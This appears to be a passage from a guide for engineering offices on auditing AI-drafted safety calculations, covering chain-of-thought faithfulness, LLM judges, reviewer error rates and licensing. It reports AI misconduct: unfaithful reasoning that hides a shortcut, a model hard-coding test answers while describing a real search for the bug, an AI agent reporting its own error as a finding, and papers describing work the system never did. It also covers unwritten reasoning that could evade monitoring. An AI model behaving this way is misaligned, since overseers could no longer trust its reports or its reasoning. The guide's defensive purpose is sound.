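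| Inserted error | School word problems | Harder multi-step arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| A wrong statement in words | 6.5% | 18.6% |

The model nearly always answered the word problems correctly despite the error, but on the harder arithmetic a wrong number usually led to a wrong answer.

The 64.5% is the most extreme result. Numerical errors changed the answer in only 16% to 19% of cases on logic and counting tasks from the same benchmark. Jia and Mu's explanation is that a wrong number is irrelevant noise unless the task is arithmetic. So the location of the error matters as well as the difficulty.

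The arithmetic result recurred with a Llama model, where the share rose with difficulty from about 12% to about 78%. A small DeepSeek model trained specifically for reasoning followed errors much less often, and its share did not rise steadily with difficulty. All three models have 7 to 9 billion parameters. A task that is hard for them may be easy for a current commercial model, so an auditor should judge difficulty relative to the model in use.

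In the study, an error near the start of the reasoning led to a wrong answer in 33.5% of cases, compared with 22.5% for an error near the end. The size of a numerical error hardly mattered, since adding 1 to a number changed the answer about as often as more than doubling it. In a long calculation, it therefore makes sense to check the early values first, including for small errors.

Deciding whether a model ignored an error or noticed and corrected it was much harder. Jia and Mu used a language model to classify the responses that still reached the correct answer. Depending on its instructions, it labeled between 4% and 89% of them as ignoring the error. The instructions did not affect the number of wrong final answers. An auditor should likewise base the result on the recommended plates, which anyone can count, and treat the model's remarks about the error as supporting detail.

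If a model ignores an error inserted into its written reasoning, the test shows only that its answer did not depend on that line. The original reasoning may still be an accurate account of how the model reached its answer, because the model may have done the same calculation internally.

Du and colleagues also found fewer decisive steps on easier problems. In their smallest model, 24% of responses were likely to end correctly from the first step onwards without thinking mode, and 61% were with it. They conclude that the model had effectively solved more of the problems before it began to write, but their test can't establish this because each rerun included fresh reasoning. The particular steps in a response often made little difference, but the model may still have needed to write some steps to reach the answer.

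### Answers without written working

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how hard a mathematics problem models can solve without writing any working. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems earlier models could solve were estimated to take such a student about 6 minutes.

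Better pretraining seems to be one reason models can reason without writing out their steps. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Perplexity measures how uncertain those predictions are. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and a team at OpenAI, 2026) reports that models with lower perplexity after pretraining are better at reasoning without a written chain of thought.

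Competition problems differ from vessel design, but a model that can solve a 40-minute problem without written working very probably doesn't need four lines of text to choose a plate. The same is true of most single-formula design checks, such as the bending stress in a simple beam or the pressure drop in a straight pipe. In these cases, a clean chain of thought is poor evidence that nothing else influenced the answer.

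A suitable recommendation is poor evidence that the written calculation is free of errors. If the model doesn't use its written reasoning to reach the answer, it can recommend a suitable plate even when a line of the calculation is wrong, and an engineer may later copy that line into another design. The filed calculation needs its own check even when everyone agrees with the result.

If a program does the calculation, the model's text no longer affects the arithmetic, but an old drawing could still influence the value the model chooses for E.

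A model is more likely to need its written intermediate results in longer work, such as solving a pipe network where forty pressures depend on one another or taking a design through several rounds of changes. Step interventions are more informative in such work, and a wrong early value is more dangerous. The point at which a model needs its intermediate results will probably shift as pretraining improves.

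### Through the text or around it

Step interventions change the reasoning one piece at a time. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) ask more generally whether the information that determines the answer reaches it through the written reasoning or directly from the prompt. They set three requirements for a faithful chain of thought.

- It is sufficient if the text is enough to determine the answer.
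- It is complete if the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer once the text is known.
- It is necessary if changing the text changes the answer.

An auditor can check sufficiency without access to the inside of the model, as long as the full text is available. A second model reads the reasoning without the prompt and gives a probability p for each possible answer. The uncertainty, or entropy, is:

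H = −Σ p log₂ p

If the second model assigns 95% probability to 8 mm plate and 5% to 10 mm, H is 0.29 bits. If it assigns 50% to each, H is 1 bit. A low value means that the text points clearly to one answer. The vessel's four lines would produce a low value because line 4 gives the chosen plate, so the auditor should remove that line before measuring H. Even then, a low value would not show that the first model used the text.

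Completeness and necessity are harder to measure. One method blocks the part of the model that produces the answer from reading either the prompt or the reasoning, then measures how much the answer probabilities change. Another calculates how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the model's internal representation of each token, then compares the total sensitivity for the prompt's tokens with the total for the reasoning's tokens.

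To validate these measures, Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The entropy and sensitivity measures ranked Qwen as more faithful, as expected, but the blocking measure of necessity ranked it as less faithful. The blocking measure of completeness was also unreliable because, in a model trained to repair code, it depended heavily on how certain the model already was of its answer. This weakness would particularly affect engineering work, because models are often nearly certain when doing routine calculations.

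The validation is weak because it used only two models, and a measure unrelated to faithfulness would rank two models correctly half the time. For now, these measures are better suited to comparing versions of a model during development than to judging a single calculation.

Their use in training may matter more to engineers. Jia and colleagues reduced the training reward for direct routes from prompt to answer. One of their test cases was code repair, where a model can hard-code the expected answers to the visible tests in a table while its reasoning describes a real search for the bug. After this change, the models disclosed such shortcuts in their reasoning more often. The models in these experiments had at most 12 billion parameters.

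### What examining the internals adds

A chain of thought can be consistent from start to finish and still omit how the model reached the answer. Barez and colleagues conclude that when a model takes a hidden shortcut, only examining its internals will reveal it. The most detailed method available is an attribution graph, which traces which patterns of activity inside the model contributed to a piece of its output, and through which intermediate patterns.

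Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used such graphs on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, some internal features did part of the calculation, while others worked like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying. Both the answer and the described method were correct, so the mismatch would not matter to someone who only needed the sum.

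In a more worrying example, a trigonometry prompt included the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation in several steps, including a cosine of 0.8, and arrived at 4. The graph showed that the model had worked backwards from the hint, choosing 0.8 because that value would lead to 4.

An auditor might suspect that the model worked backward in the vessel calculation, choosing E to fit the 8 mm plate on the drawing. The plate is thick enough only if E is at least 0.915, and the model wrote 1.0 without giving a source. An attribution graph could in principle show whether the 8 mm on the drawing contributed to that value.

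Few auditors will be able to build such a graph. The method needs the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and a record of its internal activity while it wrote the output. Customers of hosted models get neither. An office that runs a downloaded model has both, but it also needs specialists to build the graphs and work out what each feature represents. This specialist work takes most of the effort, and Jia and Mu describe the method as labour-intensive and limited to individual examples.

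Both examples from Lindsey and colleagues are short calculations with a single number as the answer. A hazard analysis may contain hundreds of judgements, based on retrieved documents, program results and text the model wrote much earlier. Someone would have to trace each judgement separately and then connect the traces. Tracing how a model adds 36 and 59 doesn't show that this is feasible for a full engineering report.

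Probes take less compute. They are small classifiers that learn to predict something about a model from its internal activity. Jia and Mu trained one to predict whether Gemma would ignore an inserted error. It was right 79.4% of the time, compared with about 67% for always guessing the more common outcome. On a smaller set of cases labeled by a human reader, it was right 66.7% of the time, compared with 60.6% for always guessing "ignored."

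Such figures can be misleading. Another of their probes, which sorted responses into three groups, at first scored 99.9%. But its labels came from a search for correction words such as "wait" and "actually", and some of the inserted errors contained such words. With better labels, the same method scored 75.0%.

The researchers also tried to change the model's behaviour by altering its activity along the directions the probes had found. Most attempts failed, and the strongest changed the model's behaviour in about a quarter of the cases where it had followed an error. A probe can therefore be a useful warning signal even though it doesn't identify the cause. It can't replace step interventions, because an office would have to run many of them to get the labels for training the probe.

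The auditor can test for backward reasoning in the vessel analysis without examining the model's internals. In the earlier tests where the drawing shows 12 mm, the auditor should record the joint efficiency as well as the plate thickness. If the model writes a joint efficiency of 1.0 when the drawing shows 8 mm and 0.70 when it shows 12 mm, though the specification requires spot radiography both times, it is choosing the value to fit the drawing.

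## Choose reviewers, human and machine, and measure what they miss

Testing one vessel calculation with altered drawings and edited reasoning takes many runs. A design office with hundreds of calculations can't test each one this way, so it depends on reviewers to notice which ones are wrong. It has to choose those reviewers and measure what they miss.

### Five kinds of reviewer

The entries in this table are tendencies, and any of these reviewers can do better or worse on a given package.

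| Reviewer | Tends to catch | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model that wrote the analysis | Steps that contradict each other, such as a result of 8.61 mm followed by 8 mm plate | Its own wrong assumptions, such as a joint efficiency of 1.0 |
| An independent engineer | Premises that don't fit the plant, such as steady pressure in a vessel that fills fifty times a day | Small slips deep in a long package |
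| A second model | Wrong arithmetic, and statements that disagree with the record | Mistakes it shares with the first model, and facts that are in no document |
| Several models | Slips that only one of them makes | Errors that most of them make |
| People, models and programs together | Most of the above, if each gets suitable work | Anything that each reviewer assumes another has checked |

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, shows how weak an author's check of their own work can be. It describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. Astra set the models' token limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer, and then reported those failures as a key finding about the models. Someone had to ask why those runs returned no answer, because recounting them would not have exposed the mistake.

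A second model is well suited to checking a report against the record of the work. Inc. Russia's *Новости* (2026) covers a Carnegie Mellon University test in which nine AI systems worked on 15 open scientific problems and GPT-6 Astra judged the 135 resulting papers. GPT-6 Astra failed 114 of them on scientific integrity, mostly for describing work the system had not done. Some papers also gave figures that contradicted the system's logs. Scientists agreed with the judge about the direction of the research in every case, but about its scientific quality in only about two-thirds of cases.

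Adding more models helps less than one might expect, because they can misjudge the same claims. If three reviewers each misjudge 20% of claims, their majority vote is wrong on 10.4% of claims when their errors are independent, but on 20%, no better than a single reviewer, when they always misjudge the same ones.

*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared single models with majority votes on 200 pieces of reasoning whose steps already had correct labels. The best single model was 67.7% accurate and a majority vote was 68.7% accurate. On a second set of 200 questions, GPT-OSS-20B was 60.9% accurate alone, but a majority vote was only 26.8% accurate because the other five models were much worse and outvoted it. These are small models. Stronger ones would make fewer mistakes, but they could still make the same mistakes as each other.

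The same researchers tested a mix of reviewers on ten school maths problems. Fifteen doctoral students in computer science checked the models' reasoning, first as the only reviewers and then alongside models and programs. Single models had F1 scores of 0.30 to 0.50, the students 0.77 and the mix 0.89. For the mix, a model divided the text by its logical structure, and each part went to a suitable kind of reviewer. When the text was divided at random or into fixed lengths, the mix scored 0.40, well below the students alone. Ten easy problems are too few to settle much, but an office should at least divide a calculation by claims rather than pages.

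### Judges that don't know the right answer

An LLM judge is a language model that grades or criticises a model's output. When it reviews an analysis of a new vessel, it has no answer key. *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) studied judges in this position. The judge, GPT-4o in most tests, checked only whether the written steps supported the conclusion, and the model being judged then revised its answer.

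In the first experiment, each model solved 500 school maths problems, with and without a confident wrong hint from the user. The hint lowered accuracy by 4.0 to 8.8 percentage points. After the judge criticised the answers in a firm tone, accuracy rose by 2.6 to 6.4 points. Llama 3.3 70B went from 96.2% to 90.2% with the hint, then to 96.6% after the criticism. In one case it had added 20 and 25 to get 45, but answered 50 to match the hint. The judge pointed out the contradiction, and the model changed its answer to 45.

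Part of this gain may come from an instruction, because in that example the judge also told the model not to prioritise outside hints. No comparison group received only this instruction. A polite version of the criticism worked less well, and lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 95.4% to 94.4%. But in the printed example the polite judge repeated the wrong hint and suggested that the model had missed a fee, and the model then invented one. It is therefore hard to separate the effect of politeness from that of bad advice.

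The second experiment used short stories with a trap in the causal reasoning, such as a hidden third factor behind a correlation. The models first answered 33% to 52% of the questions correctly. The audits detected 77% to 91% of the errors, but about half of the detected errors remained after revision. The models also abandoned 21% to 32% of their correct answers. In the most demanding version of the audit, accuracy rose by 9.7 points for Llama and 8.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, barely changed for two other models, and fell by 2.2 for GPT-4o.

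Chang and Geng report using 1,000 stories, with a margin of error of 3 points. However, all the accuracy figures match whole numbers of cases out of 226. If they actually used 226 stories, the margins are about twice as wide, but the two large gains would still exceed them.

An office should therefore treat a judge's criticism as a reason to check a calculation. If the office lets the model revise automatically, the model may replace correct values as well as wrong ones.

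The choice of judge also affects the results. When GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-4o as judge of the same responses, the share of correct answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared to abandon rose from 17.1% to 33.3%, and three of the five models moved to a worse category. Chang and Geng conclude that weak judges give false assurance. GPT-5.2 is probably the more accurate judge, but the disagreement alone doesn't prove which is right.

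Every version of the audit failed on 51 of the stories. In these, the models' reasoning consistently supported the wrong conclusion, so the judge had no contradiction to find. The vessel calculation has the same problem. A joint efficiency of 1.0 gives a required thickness of 7.31 mm, and 8 mm plate satisfies that, so a judge that sees only the calculation could reasonably pass it. To check the joint efficiency, the judge also needs the specification and UW-12.

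All the models tested are now old. The 51 cases are more likely to remain relevant than the percentages, because even a skilled check for consistency can't reveal an error in consistent work.

### An agent that audits itself before acting

Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Before You Commit*, built the audit into the agent. The aim is to stop an unsupported statement before the agent acts on it or saves it to memory. The method has five steps:

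1. The model writes four lines of reasoning, each in a different style, such as starting from evidence or from assumptions.
2. The software picks two that differ in structure.
3. An audit looks for six faults, including missing assumptions, circular reasoning and unjustified inferences. For each fault it records the step and what would count as a repair.
4. The model rewrites only the faulty steps.
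5. The audit runs again, for up to ten rounds, and the agent then uses the better of the two results.

In one example, the model had to give the seating capacity of an arena. It estimated 3,500 to 4,000 and chose 3,700. The audit flagged the estimate as unjustified, and the repair replaced it with a sourced figure.

The researchers tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on six sets of questions. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B on questions that require facts from several documents.

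| Method | Reasoning with no detected fault | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 24.9% | 38.3% |
| Debate between several agents | 36.7% | 43.1% |
| Self-audit | 81.4% | 43.7% |
| Self-audit method without the audit step | 42.7% | 43.8% |

The audit nearly doubled the share of reasoning without detected faults, but it did not make the answers more accurate. The same audit procedure guided the repairs and counted the remaining faults, so the measure favours the method. Yuan and colleagues call the improved reasoning "faithful", but they measure whether it is supported, and their tests don't show whether it produced the answer.

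The tests also involved only answering questions, so they don't show how often the audit would prevent a harmful action, such as sending a wrong plate thickness to a supplier. An office could still adopt the rule that every criticism must name the faulty line and what would fix it. For the vessel, "cite the row of UW-12 that gives E for spot radiography" is much easier to check than "justify the joint efficiency".

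### Preference for a model's own work

A model may also be a biased judge of its own output, but this bias is hard to measure. Huang and colleagues subtracted the rate at which a model approved another model's reasoning from the rate at which it approved its own. The difference was +44.4 percentage points for GPT-OSS-20B and −11.3 for a small DeepSeek model. However, there were only two sources of reasoning, and both judges approved more of GPT-OSS-20B's, so the scores may reflect better reasoning rather than favouritism.

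*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing how a judge ranks its own answer to a medical question with how outside judges rank the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did, even when that answer rarely came first. Judges favoured answers from other models in their own family by about the same amount. Removing the scoring criteria did not weaken the bias. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced the bias by only about 8%, so hiding the names is a poor safeguard.

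*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that also process images. All of them favoured their own output, and nine of the 12 scores for how one Qwen-based model treated another were favourable. Choosing a more capable judge may not help. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, and Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that greater capability did not reduce the bias and could make it worse.

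The same bias could arise when an office asks a model to choose between its own calculation and an engineer's correction, so the model that wrote 7.31 mm should not decide whether 8.61 mm is right.

Self-preference may also have affected the Carnegie Mellon test, where GPT-6 Astra judged its own papers along with others. It wrote 11 of the 21 papers that passed. The scientists partly agreed with its judgments, but that doesn't rule out a bias towards its own papers.

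Some evidence suggests that models can write good reviews. Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* reports on a Harvard comparison of 134 human reviews of academic papers with reviews by Claude Opus. GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in every pair. Three former journal editors read ten of the pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time. GPT-5.5 and the editors were rating the quality of the reviews, not counting the errors each review found.

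An office should use a model from a different vendor for a second opinion and give it the source documents. Using a different vendor removes a model's preference for work from its own family. The two models may still miss the same errors, because they probably learned from many of the same texts.

### People who review automated advice

Professionals also tend to accept a machine's wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

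The evidence is mixed on whether explanations help people judge AI advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people received AI advice on tasks such as law-school admission questions. Explanations made them more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), 731 people solved mazes with AI help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the advice easier to check.

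The effort of checking probably explains much of the difference, which fits Fok's earlier conclusion that explanations help when they let people verify the answer. An engineer can look up "E = 0.85, UW-12, spot radiography" in a minute, but three fluent paragraphs about weld quality take longer to check and may lead a busy engineer to skip the check. None of these participants were checking engineering calculations, so an office should measure the effect on its own staff.

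### Judge the conclusion before reading the reasons

One way to reduce the influence of a justification is to withhold it at first. For the vessel, the reviewer would work in this order:

1. Calculate the thickness from the specification and the code, and write down the result of 8.61 mm.
2. Look at the model's recommendation of 8 mm and record whether to accept it.
3. Read the justification to find where the two calculations differ.

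For a judgement that has no formula, such as the severity of a leak, the reviewer records a rating and a reason before seeing the model's. It also helps if the reviewer lists hazards before reading the model's draft, because the draft can limit which hazards they look for.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested part of this idea with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Recording an answer first did not make the task take longer.

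The order protects a reviewer's independence but can make them stubborn. An office that adopts it needs a rule for settling any disagreement by the specification and the code, regardless of who answered first.

A machine reviewer can also miss more after reading a plausible chain of thought, as Brodsky reports in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (2026).

### Plant known errors

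An office can measure its reviewers by planting errors in a copy of a package and counting how many they find. Someone who isn't reviewing plants the errors and keeps a list of them. The reviewers work separately, with their usual time and documents.

Suppose the package has 200 claims and 30 of them contain planted errors. Reviewer A finds 21 and reviewer B finds 18.

| | B finds | B misses | Total |
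|---|---|---|---|
| A finds | 15 | 6 | 21 |
| A misses | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Total | 18 | 12 | 30 |

Together they find 21 + 18 − 15 = 24 errors. A misses 30% and B misses 40%. If their misses were independent, both would miss 12%, and the expected total would be:

30 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.4) = 26.4

Reviewer A finds 21 of the 30 planted errors, and B adds only three more. B would have added 5.4 on average if their misses were independent, which suggests that they tend to miss the same errors. A sample of 30 doesn't prove this, since by chance alone both reviewers would catch 15 or more of the same errors about 6% of the time. The sample is also too small to rank the reviewers, because A's true rate could be anywhere from about 52% to 83%, and B's from 42% to 75%.

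The six errors that both missed are the most useful result. If most of them involve unstated assumptions, the office needs a reviewer who is good at finding those. A third reviewer who finds only 12 of the 30 errors, including four of these six, would raise the total found from 24 to 28, while one who finds more than 12 but only the same errors as A would add nothing.

The example also shows that estimating the number of errors from overlap alone, as with the hazard lists, can undercount them. The wildlife-survey method would give 21 × 18 / 15 = 25.2, nearly five fewer than the actual 30, because the misses are not independent.

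The count has to include false alarms, since a reviewer who flags all 200 claims would find every planted error. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because a reviewer who approves everything without reading it is right about 170 of the 200 claims, or 85%. Huang and colleagues suggest that planting errors at three levels of difficulty could expose such reviewers, but they give no results. A careful reviewer would approve more of the hard errors than the easy ones, while a careless one would approve nearly all of both.

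Planted errors can also suggest how many real ones remain. If A and B find 8 real errors along with 80% of the planted ones, the estimated number of real errors is 8 / 0.8 = 10, so about two are left. This assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, and they are often harder for several reasons:

- Changing one value usually leaves a contradiction. If someone changes E from 0.85 to 1.0 but leaves the thickness at 8.61 mm, simple arithmetic exposes the change. A model that assumes 1.0 from the start writes 7.31 mm, and everything agrees.
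- People plant errors they can think of, and nobody plants the hazard that the whole office has overlooked.
- Most planted errors are in a single line, while real ones may be omissions or conflicts between two documents.
- Reviewers who know about the test look harder, and a package with 30 errors keeps them alert in a way that a package with one does not.

The best source of realistic errors is the office's own history of mistakes that reached a late stage. After planting one, the person running the test should recalculate everything that depends on it, so that the numbers are consistent. Some tests should remove a load or a hazard instead of changing a value. The altered copy must stay out of the project files, or a planted error could end up in a real vessel.

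## Decide whether the analysis can be accepted

The auditor now knows that the vessel needs plate at least 8.61 mm thick, that nobody has checked the effect of repeated loading, and that the old drawing makes the model more likely to choose 8 mm. Someone has to use these findings to decide whether to accept the analysis.

Safety engineers already accept work from colleagues whose thinking they can't inspect and from structural analysis programs whose code few users have read. They rely on independent verification, tool qualification, safety cases and a named engineer who takes responsibility. An engineering office can apply all four to a model's analysis, although none of them fits a general-purpose model perfectly.

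### Independent verification

NASA has a permanent programme that verifies the software for its most important missions. In *IV&V Assurance Case Design for Artemis II*, Whitman, Amoroso and colleagues describe it as technically, managerially and financially independent. Broadly, this means the verifiers choose their own methods, decide what to examine, and have a budget that the project can't cut.

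The managerial and financial parts are easy to apply to an analysis written by a model. A project manager who receives a draft in one day should not be able to shorten the review because the draft was produced quickly, and the verifiers should choose which calculations they redo.

Technical independence is harder to achieve. Offices usually get it by bringing in a different person, assuming that two people seldom make the same mistake for the same reason. A second model gives less protection because it may make the same mistakes as the first. An engineer who starts from the model's list of inputs isn't fully independent either. The auditor's recalculation of the shell was independent because the auditor took the values from the specification and UW-12.

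### Tool qualification

Makers of cars and aircraft have to justify their trust in the software tools they use. Under Part 8 of ISO 26262, the car safety standard, the developer first asks whether a fault in the tool could put an error into a safety-related product or let one through. If it could, the developer asks how likely later steps are to prevent or catch the error. The developer uses the answers to assign a tool confidence level from 1 to 3. Level 1, which requires no qualification, applies if the tool can't affect safety or if there is high confidence that its errors will be prevented or caught. At levels 2 and 3, the developer needs evidence to qualify the tool, such as a record of past use, an assessment of how the tool's maker developed it, or tests against its specification.

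DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, defines when a tool must be qualified, and DO-330 sets out how to qualify it. A tool needs qualification if it replaces or reduces a required step and nobody verifies its output. Such a tool has to meet level 1, the strictest of five levels, if it writes code for the most critical software. A tool that could miss an error but not introduce one normally has to meet level 5. The requirement rises to level 4 if the software is highly critical and the developer uses the tool's results to justify dropping other checks.

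Both standards are meant for a particular version of a tool, in a known configuration, doing a defined job. A general-purpose model has no specification that covers every engineering question, so it can't be fully tested against one. Customers can't examine how the vendor developed it, and past use is good evidence only for similar tasks on the same version. NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance* lists other differences from conventional software, including probabilistic behaviour and susceptibility to drift and supply-chain changes.

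An office doesn't have to qualify the model if it verifies all of the model's output. The safety of the design then depends on that check, so the office needs to know how many errors its reviewers catch. The office can also have the model write a program, such as the one for shell thickness, and qualify the program instead. An engineer still has to check the joint efficiency entered into the program.

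Engineers can also start relying on an unqualified tool without noticing. Suppose one model drafts the calculations, a second reviews them, and the engineers gradually stop checking because the second model rarely finds errors. The second model has now replaced a required check, so it would need qualification under the aviation rules.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British nuclear operators have to produce one. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) quotes the underlying UK principle that operators must demonstrate "effective understanding and control of the hazards" at their site.

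For the vessel, the main claim might be that the shell will safely hold 2 MPa throughout its service life. Supporting claims would cover the plate thickness, the quality of the welds, repeated loading and the relief valve. Each needs evidence from outside the argument, such as the X-ray records for the welds. A model's stated justification can supply the argument, but it doesn't count as evidence, so the safety case has a gap if the only support for a joint efficiency of 1.0 is that the model wrote it.

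Several researchers have proposed that models write assurance arguments or look for "defeaters", which are reasons an argument might fail. Graydon and Lehman, two NASA engineers, reviewed 14 works on these proposals in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025). Only eight of the works described a study of how well the idea works, and none of those studies showed that it works.

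Four of the works quizzed models about the notation for safety arguments, such as how many kinds of element it has. The answers are in manuals available online, and someone who knows the notation may still write a bad argument. Six tested whether models could reproduce arguments or defeaters that people had written. In one of these, a model looked for defeaters to 58 statements about the Large Hadron Collider, and the researchers reported that it completely identified more than half of them. Graydon and Lehman point out that the human-written examples predate the models' training cut-off, so a model may have remembered them. Most were also small academic examples that omit much of what a real certification needs.

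The studies used older models, and newer ones would probably score higher. That would not resolve the objections, because a better model may also have memorized more published examples.

Graydon and Lehman list 14 open questions, several of them about the people who supervise the model. Supervising a draft is a different task from writing one, and nobody had measured how well people do it for safety arguments. They also ask what a model should be compared with. If it is useful because it has learned common defeaters, a printed checklist of them might help people just as much. They doubt that a model saves much work, since thinking takes most of the effort and a model mostly saves typing. They conclude that these tools remain "experimental".

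### A named engineer

The ASME code neither requires nor forbids the use of computer programs in vessel design. Its foreword makes designers responsible for the technical assumptions in the programs they use and for how they apply those programs. Applied to a language model, this rule would make the engineer who files the calculation responsible for the 1.0. The code also requires an inspector to verify that the calculations are on file, which doesn't involve redoing them, so the office can't count on the inspector to find the error.

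The code of ethics of the US National Society of Professional Engineers similarly bars engineers from signing plans outside their competence or plans prepared without their direction and control. In 2024 the society's ethics board considered the case of an engineer who gave only a cursory review to design documents from an AI drafting tool. The documents omitted safety features that local rules required. The board accepted the use of the tool but found that the engineer had not kept proper control of the work.

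"Direction and control" is hard to apply to a model. A senior engineer can ask a junior why they chose a joint efficiency and learn something from the answer. A model will also give a reason, but earlier tests showed that it may not be the real one. A model also has no licence to lose. The signature's value therefore comes mostly from the checks done before signing, and an engineer who signs 300 calculations in an afternoon has accepted responsibility for them without having control of them.

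### The nuclear licensing test

The most open debate over whether expert review is enough has been in nuclear licensing. The Department of Energy (2026) announced in March that Everstar's AI tool Gordian had turned a safety analysis for a generic gas-cooled reactor into a 208-page draft of part of a licence application. This took one day, whereas a team usually takes four to six weeks. An expert then checked the draft for accuracy, missing information and consistency, and found that it showed "quality, rigor, and depth".

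Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) reports that the draft covered only chapter 5 of an application. Experts had written the source documents and the instructions, which told the tool to cite its sources and check its work at each step. The reviewer called the result consistent with a "Revision 0 document", a first version that people expect to revise. The draft had gaps because the source analysis was preliminary, but the tool identified missing and inconsistent information.

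The tool also had trouble distinguishing safety limits from operating ranges, a confusion that could make a vessel unsafe. Suppose the vessel normally runs at up to 1.8 MPa, and a draft gives that figure as the design pressure. With the correct joint efficiency of 0.85, the required thickness falls from 8.61 to 7.74 mm, and the 8 mm plate appears to pass. A reviewer could easily accept the 1.8 MPa figure because it comes from a real document.

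Guerra and Khlaaf had objected to such uses of AI four months before the announcement. Their main argument is that the people responsible for a plant's risks come to understand them through the work of writing the safety analysis, which requires engineers to work out what could go wrong, compare designs and explain why the plant is safe. If a model writes the analysis, the operator may not gain that understanding.

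In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… ..would AI do any better?*, Bloomfield (2025) distinguishes people who write good safety cases because they struggle from people who write good ones despite struggling. A tool that removes the struggle would harm the first group's work and help the second's. He expects the burden of proof to change over time, so that engineers who now have to justify using AI may later have to justify not using it.

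Guerra and Khlaaf also argue that a model's draft may contain subtle errors that reviewers miss because they tend to trust automated output. They say that reviewing carefully enough to catch these errors would probably take longer than writing the document without AI.

The evidence for this second argument is mixed. It includes scores below 50% on short factual questions, but the models tested are now old and had to answer from memory, whereas Gordian worked from supplied documents. These scores are compared with the 95% to 99% reliability expected of nuclear systems, but the share of quiz questions a model answers correctly is a different kind of quantity from the reliability of a safety system. The evidence also includes a study in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower, but the study used tools from early 2025 and did not involve safety documents. Automation bias is the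 best supported part of the argument, as the radiologists who followed wrong advice showed.

The department replies that "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate". Jackson Harter, a scientist at Idaho National Laboratory, told Cowboy State Daily that AI gets the work perhaps 70% to 90% of the way, and that the expert has to examine it and remains responsible. Expert review addresses the argument about errors if the experts catch them, but the argument about understanding still applies, because the plant's operator could learn little from a document even if a reviewer corrected every mistake in it.

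The argument about understanding applies fairly weakly to this test. Experts had already written the safety analysis, and the tool rearranged it for a different regulator, so much of the thinking was already done. The argument applies more strongly when a model drafts the first analysis of a new design, as in the Idaho study of document quality. Still, the trouble with safety limits suggests that the conversion was more than clerical work.

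Laura de Sousa Oliveira, a chemist at the University of Wyoming, takes a position between the two. Her group tests its AI tools on calculations with known answers before trusting them. But she told the same newspaper that she wouldn't want students to use AI while they are learning the methods.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The published results report how long the tool took to write the draft, but not how long the expert spent reviewing it or how many errors remained. There was only one reviewer, and no team did the same job by hand for comparison. Guerra and Khlaaf have no direct measurement either. They claim that AI can't make licensing faster and cheaper while licensing still serves its purpose. This goes further than the NASA review they cite, in which Graydon and Lehman found only that nobody had shown a benefit.

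A useful trial would have several teams prepare the same chapter from the same source documents, half of them starting from a model's draft. It would measure three things:

- the total hours, including review and corrections;
- the serious errors left in the final version, counted by engineers who don't know how each team worked;
- how well each team can answer questions about the plant without the document, such as why a limit has its value and what happens if a barrier fails.

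If the teams with drafts left no more errors than the teams without them but answered the questions less well, validation would be working, but Guerra and Khlaaf would still be right about understanding. If the teams with drafts did as well on both and took less time, the objection would be wrong for that kind of document.

The trial would need about 60 planted errors in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing teams that remove 90% of them from teams that remove 70%. It would need more if members of a team tend to miss the same errors.

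Some of this evidence may become available. Slides from Idaho National Laboratory in the NRC's *AI For Permitting* call for strict verification of AI results, experts who ask the questions a regulator would ask, and measured error rates. The energy department plans an AI agent to review drafts against the regulator's guidance and a rubric to grade confidence in Gordian's work. The agent and rubric would help measure a document's quality, but they would not show what the operator understands.

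### The regulator's own use of AI

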